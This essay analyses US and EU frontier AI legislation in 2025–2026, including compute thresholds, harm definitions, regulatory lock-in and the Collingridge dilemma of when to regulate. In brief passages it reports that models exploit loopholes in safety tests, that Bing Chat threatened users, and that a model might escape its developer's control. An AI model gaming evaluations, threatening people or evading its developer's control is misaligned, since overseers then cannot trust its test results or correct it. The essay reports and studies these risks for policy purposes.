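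Pierson thought politics was even more prone to lock-in than markets. Market competition does not eliminate poor laws, politicians may leave office before a reform's benefits appear, and constitutions are designed to make laws hard to change.

### Four legislatures and two templates

Suppose four legislatures each choose between two template laws, with invented numbers for what each law is worth. Template A is worth 8 to a legislature, and template B, which is better designed, is worth 10. Either is worth 1 more for each other jurisdiction that uses it, because companies complain less and officials can share their experience. The first three legislatures adopt A, perhaps because nobody has written B yet.

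| Situation | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Value by itself | 8 | 10 |
| Value to the fourth legislature | 8 + 3 = 11 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Value to each if all four use it | 8 + 3 = 11 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

The fourth legislature chooses A. Each of the four then gets 11, although each would get 13 if they all used B. A legislature that switched alone would drop to 10. Three that switched together would get 12 each, but they would have to trust one another to switch.

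A good enough alternative breaks the pattern of each legislature adopting A. If B is worth 12, the fourth legislature prefers it because A would give it only 11. One of the first three would then get 10 by staying with A (8 + 2) and 13 by moving to B (12 + 1), so it has a reason to switch unless the burden of rewriting its law exceeds 3. The next legislature chooses B only if B's advantage over A exceeds the number of jurisdictions already using A. After ten adoptions of A, B would have to be worth more than 18.

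The example depends on why the first three legislatures chose A. If both templates had been available, the first legislature would have picked B and the rest would have followed. In California the stricter bill came first, and Newsom vetoed it when no other state had a frontier AI law to copy, so lock-in can't explain the veto. Lock-in could only explain why later legislatures that might have passed something stronger did not.

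New York comes closest to such a case. Its legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, and its governor then negotiated a replacement based on the text of California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical frameworks and model reports. CSIS suggests that the final, less controversial version of SB 53 may have had a lock-in effect on New York and on a bill in Massachusetts.

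With the numbers above, though, one earlier adopter would not have been enough, because New York would have got 9 from A and 10 from B. Perhaps California counts for much more than an average state, since so many developers are based there. But industry had also fought the New York bill, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws in the same month that Hochul signed the bill. Those pressures could have produced a weaker text even if California had passed nothing.

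### Where the figure of 10²⁶ came from

The most widely copied number in American frontier AI law, a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, began as a temporary default. Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until the department defined them, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if developers trained them mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Trump revoked the order before the department had finished its rule, but California's legislators had already copied the 10²⁶ threshold.

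| Text | Compute threshold (operations) | Who could change its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | The Commerce Department |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶, and over $100 million in training costs | A state agency, from 2027 |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | The legislature, with yearly advice |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 bill | 10²⁶ | A Commerce official, who could only raise it |
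| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The AI Office, which can add smaller models individually |

The computation threshold stayed the same from the executive order to SB 53, but officials lost the power to revise it. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have let a state agency set a new threshold, though the old one would have stayed in force if the agency did nothing. SB 53 gave no agency that power. It also covers only models trained on broad data for general use, so it excludes a specialised biology model, however much computation went into training it.

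European negotiators knew about the American threshold and chose one ten times lower. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026 and only three above the American one, so the EU's top tier covered roughly six times as many models. The negotiators were writing their rules at around the same time as the order's drafters, before any American state had a law on the subject, so they gave up little by choosing their own number.

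### How well the threshold tracks danger

Anthropic's Mythos was not among the three models that CSIS counted above 10²⁶, although its skill at finding security flaws had led the White House to consider government reviews before release. Mythos may well be above the threshold, but Anthropic does not publish its training computation, so outsiders could not tell from public estimates whether the law covered the model that worried the government most.

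Some risky models probably fall below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did, although CAISI, the federal testing centre, had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

Better training methods make the problem worse over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* reports that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. If that rate continued from October 2023, training would become about 4.8 times as efficient in three years. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train at the beginning would then take about 2 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold and above the European one. Under SB 53, even a large developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model that is below its threshold.

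Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews instead calls for classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These tests measure the danger of cyberattacks more directly than compute does, and their use shows that federal officials were not bound to the old compute threshold. But a company can't run such a test before the model exists, so it can't use one to find out in advance whether a rule on training would apply. Compute thresholds remain useful for that purpose, even though they are poor at ranking models by danger.

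### Fifty people and a billion dollars

The harm definition has changed more often than the compute threshold. An early version of SB 1047, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered mass-casualty weapons, and damage of at least $500 million from cyberattacks or from crimes a model commits by itself. The final bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity and adjusted the dollar figures for inflation each year. It did not define how many deaths counted as mass casualties.

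The first version of New York's RAISE Act set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows. California chose more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York then adopted California's definition, as did the June federal draft, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the figure of 50 people.

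Copying California made New York's law stricter on casualties. New York also adopted a risk that SB 1047 had not listed separately, a model escaping its developer's control. But California had doubled SB 1047's damage threshold and dropped its clause covering comparable harms. None of the American bills that CSIS examined includes large-scale manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice treats as a compulsory risk.

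The findings in SB 53 don't explain why the thresholds are 50 people or $1 billion. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident matters at least as much as the numbers. A model that helped with twenty separate attacks, each injuring ten people, would have contributed to 200 injuries without meeting the casualty threshold.

### A reason to promise less

A law's incentives can also leave legislatures with weak rules. SB 53 fines a large developer that breaks its own framework, but not one whose framework commits it to little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, points out that a company could commit to essentially nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework.

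Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise an ambitious safeguard. It thinks it has a 20% chance of falling short in a given year, and that officials would notice half the time. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the promise costs up to $100,000 a year in expected fines (0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million). If the company leaves the promise out, it risks no such fines, even if it plans to build the safeguard anyway.

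That is a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit could also bring bad publicity and force it to disclose internal documents. The incentive probably affects wording most. A cautious lawyer would rather write that the company "aims to" do something than that it "will" do it.

Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. The timing is weak evidence that SB 53 prompted the change, because Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite seven months before Newsom signed the law. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's stated reasons and don't mention fear of liability under the law.

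The separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to meet their legal duties fit the theory better. A company with two documents can keep ambitious goals in its voluntary policy and limit the legal one to commitments it is sure it can meet. Nathan Calvin has complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use, which is the sort of gap one would expect. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, because a document that must cover a list of statutory subjects has a different purpose from a company's own policy.

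A company that keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework may not gain much protection. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them, so the attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy counts too. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in the legal framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. No court has yet ruled on either point.

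Other revisions since SB 53 don't show companies promising less. Google DeepMind raised its security standard in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks at five companies that summer. But a longer framework can contain fewer firm promises, so a better test would be to count the unconditional commitments in each company's framework before and after January 2026.

Illinois's auditors will judge whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These audits could strengthen the incentive to promise less. If they raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90%, the ambitious promise in the example would cost up to $180,000 a year, while an empty framework would still cost nothing.

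A minimum standard would limit this problem, because no company could avoid scrutiny by promising less than the minimum. New York's original bill set one by requiring reasonable safeguards, and the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write one.

### Where the template has changed

The first text to appear does not always become the template, since later state bills left out SB 1047's shutdown duty. But no jurisdiction had adopted SB 1047, so later legislatures lost no benefits of coordination by ignoring it, and dropping the duty made the rules weaker. A narrower version of the duty returned in July 2026, when the FRONTIER Act proposed letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model.

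Illinois is better evidence against lock-in. Its governor signed the law in July 2026, about nine months after SB 53, and it kept California's compute threshold while adding the audits. In the example above, a legislature had to take a template whole. Illinois didn't, and it gave up little coordination, because a company can use much the same framework in all three states and hire an auditor for one. CSIS also reports that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted a system of independent verification organisations, which it sees as the source of the verifiers in the June federal draft. (IAPP had traced them to Illinois.)

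Definitions seem harder to change than duties. The three states share a compute threshold and a definition of harm, but they differ on audits and whistleblowers, and New York has a different deadline for reporting incidents. When a state changes a definition, every company has to work out again whether the law applies to it, which isn't necessary when the state adds a duty.

A pending Michigan bill will test whether early templates lock in weak rules. According to the Reason Foundation, it covers any company that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of how many operations were used in training. CSIS thought in June that the bill might move towards California's approach as it advanced. If Michigan passes it with the spending test intact, the case for lock-in will look weaker.

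### Whether reviews can keep the rules current

California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that likes the law's narrow scope, is unsure whether the department can persuade legislators. Americans for Responsible Innovation is more hopeful, because California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year.

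The department's instructions favour the present threshold. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Training computation is a simple measure that companies plan in advance, whereas a test of dangerous abilities is hard to apply before training. The department must also adopt any definition in federal law that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53, which could replace the threshold with a better or worse one.

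The statute also asks for a definition that covers models "at the frontier", which is a different aim from covering dangerous models. Tracking the frontier means raising the computation threshold as the best models use more computation, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it, because dangerous models can then be trained with less computation. A department that did what the statute asks could therefore remove models from the law that are as dangerous as those it covers now.

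Illinois has a broader review than California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's regular incident reports must also recommend updates to the act, and that these updates are not limited to who has duties under it. The recommendations could therefore cover the definition of harm, which California's review does not. But as in California, officials can only recommend changes.

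Legislators could strengthen a review by giving the law an expiry date, an idea OSHA rejected for its chemical rule. An expiry date prevents an outdated law from surviving through neglect, but it leaves no law at all if legislators can't agree on a replacement. A safer arrangement is to let an agency revise the threshold within limits the legislature sets, as SB 1047 would have done, and to require the agency to publish its reasons if it leaves the threshold unchanged.

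### How preemption would change the incentives

Congress could solve the problem in the example by moving all four legislatures at once to template B, which is worth 13 to each of them. But it could also impose A on everyone. That would block a state that would otherwise have adopted a B worth 12, and the other states would never see how it worked.

Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that Congress could lock in a standard that can't keep up with the technology, because changing a federal law can take years even when most people agree that it needs changing. The group wants an agency with the power to adjust which models and developers the law covers, what frameworks must contain and which incidents companies must report.

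The FRONTIER Act partly guards against locking in weak rules by requiring a yearly review of the minimum requirements for frameworks, but only a new law could lower its compute threshold. The bill also bars states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, so they probably couldn't cover smaller models themselves.

A federal law would influence the states even if it overrode none of their laws. Besides its rule on definitions, California lets developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that officials judge equivalent or stricter. Illinois has a similar arrangement that also covers risk reduction and audits.

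Trahan's proposed federal floor would leave states free to go further, for instance by lowering the threshold or copying Illinois's audits. Perhaps few would, since a state that departed from the common text would lose some benefits of coordination. But if one did, the others could see what the stricter rule cost companies and whether it caught anything the federal law missed.

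## When to turn voluntary practice into law

A legislature that acts early may be stuck with a bad rule, while one that waits may face an industry that has become very hard to regulate. David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* described this problem for technology in general, and writers on regulation now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his answer

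While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, change is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. The harms are now obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later article in the UCLA Law Review, adds the political obstacle that groups with an interest in the technology have grown up around it by the time people know which controls they want.

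Frontier AI already has such groups. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), President Trump sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market and has bristled at anything that could hinder it.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, because he thought people usually make decisions about a new technology in ignorance. He also rejected attempts to put probabilities on what might happen. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs he found in cases such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence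 on specialised infrastructure. The data centres that train frontier models have most of these features.

Legislators can apply this advice to both the technology and the law. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Similarly, an agency can revise a rule more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute that other states have copied.

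Croy's main objection is that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. He also thinks people with an urgent goal may reasonably choose a less flexible path. He would develop some easily corrected options without insisting that every option be easy to correct.

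Genus and Stirling find that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it. They also see two gaps in those answers. The small, reversible steps he favored seem poorly suited to problems such as climate change that call for fast, large changes, although many small steps can add up. He also wanted the people a technology affects to take part in decisions, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could influence powerful interests. The second gap matters for AI because a few companies hold most of the evidence.

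### A timing calculation

Suppose a legislature can copy the companies' present template into law now, or wait two years. Acting now brings a net benefit *H* over those two years, which is the harm the law prevents minus the burden it imposes. The template is sound with probability *p*. If it is unsound, the legislature will have to replace it at a cost *S*, which includes the companies' cost of complying with two different laws. Waiting would reveal whether the template was sound, so a legislature that waited would never pay *S*. It should therefore act now if

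*H* > (1 − *p*) × *S*.

The numbers below are invented, with *H* = 10 and *p* = 0.6.

| Cost of replacing the template (*S*) | Expected cost, 0.4 × *S* | Better choice | When the choice would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2 | Act now | Never, whatever *p* is |
| 20 | 8 | Act now | If *p* fell below 0.5 |
| 40 | 16 | Wait | If *p* rose above 0.75 |

When *S* is 8, the legislature should act even if it is certain that the template is wrong, because two years of benefit are worth more than the cost of replacing it. A legislature that keeps the cost of correcting its law low enough therefore doesn't need to know *p*. Collingridge's advice can be read this way, although he would have distrusted the calculation.

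Review clauses lower *S*. If *S* is 40 because every change needs a new statute, letting an agency revise the template might reduce it to 15. The expected cost then falls from 16 to 6, which is below the *H* of 10, so the legislature should act. Croy would point out that the agency's work also costs something, but even if that reduced *H* to 8, acting would still be better.

Fast progress in AI raises *H*, because more can go wrong during the two years. If *H* doubles to 20, the legislature should act even when *S* is 40. But fast progress also makes a template more likely to go out of date. If *p* falls to 0.4 at the same time, the expected cost rises to 24 and waiting is better again. The speed of AI is therefore a good reason to legislate early only if legislators can change the law easily.

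The formula makes two assumptions that favour waiting. The first is that waiting will reveal whether the template is sound. If there is only a 25% chance of that, waiting saves 4 on average when *S* is 40 (0.25 × 16), which is less than *H*. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological weapons gave ambiguous results, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests. The second is that the legislature will still be able to pass the law in two years, which Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason to doubt.

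### Whether to wait for evidence

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't rank these two risks.

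Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, warned that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress. But he thought AI risk management could take decades to become as mature as it is in nuclear power, so he found it unrealistic to stop AI development until then and equally unappealing to leave it unrestricted. He wanted companies to treat their frameworks as early versions of a product, publish them while they were still rough and improve them often. He suggested that critics pay less attention to a framework's rigor and more to how often the company revised it.

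He doubted that governments could work the same way, because every change to a law means a new political fight. Setting up an agency to revise the rules is also hard to undo, since it gives particular people powers that opponents would have to fight to remove. He proposed three kinds of law that would leave more room for correction:

- laws that make companies publish their risk management practices and meet broad requirements, such as outside audits, but leave the details to them;
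- government institutes with good staff and limited powers, which legislators could later expand or cut depending on how credible the institutes became;
- laws that guide which lawsuits people can bring over AI harms, but leave the final judgements to courts.

Nine months later, California passed a law of the first kind, but without the audits. CAISI, which tests models but can't regulate them, is close to the second.

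In a 2024 article, Bommasani, Li and fifteen other researchers set a higher bar, arguing that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding evidence first can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users in February 2023, for example, the company never published a report on the cause. A clean record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was lost in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues also complain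 that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article had industry ties that it didn't disclose. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

Casper and colleagues' more useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a dangerous model, while process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to document their tests. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a required nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge.

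In the calculation, process rules usually have a lower *S*. A ban based on a badly chosen compute threshold could keep a harmless model off the market, while a duty to register models above the same threshold would only cause some unnecessary paperwork. This is why Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds in process rules, even though they are flawed measures of danger.

One list of fifteen process rules includes registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By that count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of them fully in place and the United States federal government had one, a government institute for AI. US state laws have since added several more.

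The case for legislating is strongest for cheap duties such as registration and incident reports. Independent assessment costs more and needs assessors who may not exist yet. Process rules can also become hard to change once several states share their definitions. But the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and Li later helped write the California report, whose "trust but verify" approach doesn't require proof of a catastrophe first.

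Ziosi and colleagues also use the phrase "evidence dilemma" and see SB 53 as a way to ease it. One of them, Stephen Clare, was also a lead writer of Bengio's report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, also calls for policymakers to set up reporting systems that would gather evidence from frontier developers.

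The evidence a disclosure law produces depends on what companies write down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They believe that making documents compulsory and open to scrutiny would reverse this incentive, because courts could compare a company's precautions with those of its rivals. However, SB 53's penalties depend on what a company has promised, not on what its rivals do. Casper and colleagues list a power for courts to compare companies' documents, but none of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed had it.

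### Ways to time the step

A legislature can enact a duty that begins only when a specified event happens, which is a middle course between passing a complete law now and doing nothing. This is the legal equivalent of an if-then commitment, and its value depends on choosing the right event.

One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and involves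 a system that the company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach met neither condition, so the bill probably would not have applied to it.

A trigger based on incidents also requires some harm to occur first, as happened with food and chemicals. A trigger based on a model's abilities could work earlier, but Anthropic never established whether its models had crossed the company's biological threshold. The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course by letting the Secretary of Commerce act on a finding of imminent risk, but that finding relies on an official's judgement.

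Some bills use a condition to end a restriction instead of starting one. The Sanders and Casar bill, for example, would impose a pause until a new agency exists. Crowell & Moring mention news reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until several federal safeguards are in place. Delay in Congress usually leaves the public unprotected, but under these bills it would cost the companies money, so they would have a reason to help Congress meet the condition. But Congress could fail to create the agency for many years, and a pause that long might do great harm if the dangers turned out to be small.

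Expiry dates are safer when they end a limit on regulators than when they end a safety duty. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan set a three-year limit on its freeze on state laws, so the states would have regained their powers even if Congress had agreed on nothing further. Keith reports that Utah legislator Fiefia objected even to a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in slightly under three years, which supports his point.

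With delegated thresholds, legislators create the duty and let an agency set or revise the numbers. The AI Kill Switch Act instead fixes its numbers in the bill, which would cover a system that took more than $100 million of computing to train, at American cloud prices, and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If training methods keep improving at their recent rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $21 million in three years, even if the price of computing didn't fall. An agency could lower the threshold as training costs fell. But Karnofsky's warning about agencies applies here, and officials might use the power to favour or punish particular companies.

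Legislators can also let courts decide when a voluntary practice becomes binding. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care requires reasonable precautions, and what counts as reasonable can change as practice improves, without an amendment to the law. The drawback is that a company may learn only in court that its precautions fell short. Two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

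Voluntary promises could become harder to break in the same way. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that commitments like those in the September accord between the White House and six companies can, over time, shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A practice might then gain some legal force without a vote in Congress.

Phased audits are for duties that companies can't meet yet. Illinois has set a start date of 2028, while the FRONTIER Act would delay its strictest duty until the first verifier is licensed. A fixed date gives organisations a reason to become auditors, but there may be too few of them when it arrives. Waiting for the first licence avoids this, although a government that was slow to issue licences could postpone the duty indefinitely.

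CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies in the White House accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so the auditors may have little to audit against in their first weeks. An early auditor could help a company write better controls, but would then be auditing what it had helped to write.

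### How positions moved in 2026

In 2024 Anthropic asked lawmakers mainly for disclosure and a way to verify it. By October 2026 it was circulating a bill that would let the government ask a judge to suspend a dangerous model, and OpenAI had called for mandatory federal testing. The Associated Press reports that many AI leaders said in the autumn that governments could play a crucial role in supervising development. It was unclear how this would work or how much oversight they would accept. The two companies' proposals suggest they would accept only limited oversight, since OpenAI's would not let CAISI block a release and Anthropic's contains almost no rulemaking.

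The companies' change of position is real, but it comes late in Collingridge's sequence, when they already have large revenues and political allies. They also helped to draft the binding rules they now support. That doesn't make the rules bad, but the companies' support is weak evidence that the rules are strict enough.

The White House moved less. The legislative framework it published in March asked Congress to protect children, stop electricity costs from rising sharply, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. None of these aims concerns catastrophic risk. On 29 September, the day Trump and the companies signed the accord, his vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

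Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Arnold & Porter explain that the order places no duties on companies, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition than the current one, it could change what existing laws cover. CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) that Trump announced the force in early October after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies.

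By December the administration had moved away from its March position and was setting deadlines for auditors and board committees. But the companies say only that they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, and Trump still speaks of self-policing. The accord has made company practice more uniform without making it binding.

Legislators' positions changed the most. Two years earlier, opponents of SB 1047 could say that the dangers it addressed were hypothetical. After the summer of 2026, members of both parties were proposing compulsory incident reports, independent evaluation and shutdown powers. In November, according to Lau and colleagues, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system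 malfunctions or is compromised.

Public opinion probably helped. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. The exit poll result is weaker evidence of support for safety laws than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also object to data centres for the power they use.

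Some of the pressure to legislate came from events unrelated to model safety. In late autumn, a scandal over the head of Nvidia and a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China drew attention to the company's chip sales to that country. Senator Elizabeth Warren said it showed why Congress should not trust technology executives to police themselves. Such events may create strong political support for regulation without helping lawmakers decide which safety rules to write.

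A new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. In the timing calculation, a pause that worked would reduce *H*, since less could go wrong while legislators waited, and so would strengthen the case for waiting. But a pause would be a far more burdensome law than any of the disclosure rules, and Congress would have to pass it first, under a president who opposes slowing down.

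In early December, lawmakers had not agreed on whether a federal law should displace state laws or whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press she was more hopeful about federal regulation than a year earlier, partly because state laws had put pressure on Congress. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that Democrats look for ways to align their bills with the White House's March framework. That might avoid a veto, but the framework leaves out most of what the frontier safety bills aim to do.

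Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill in the coming session. More states may therefore copy California's template before Congress decides whether to replace it.
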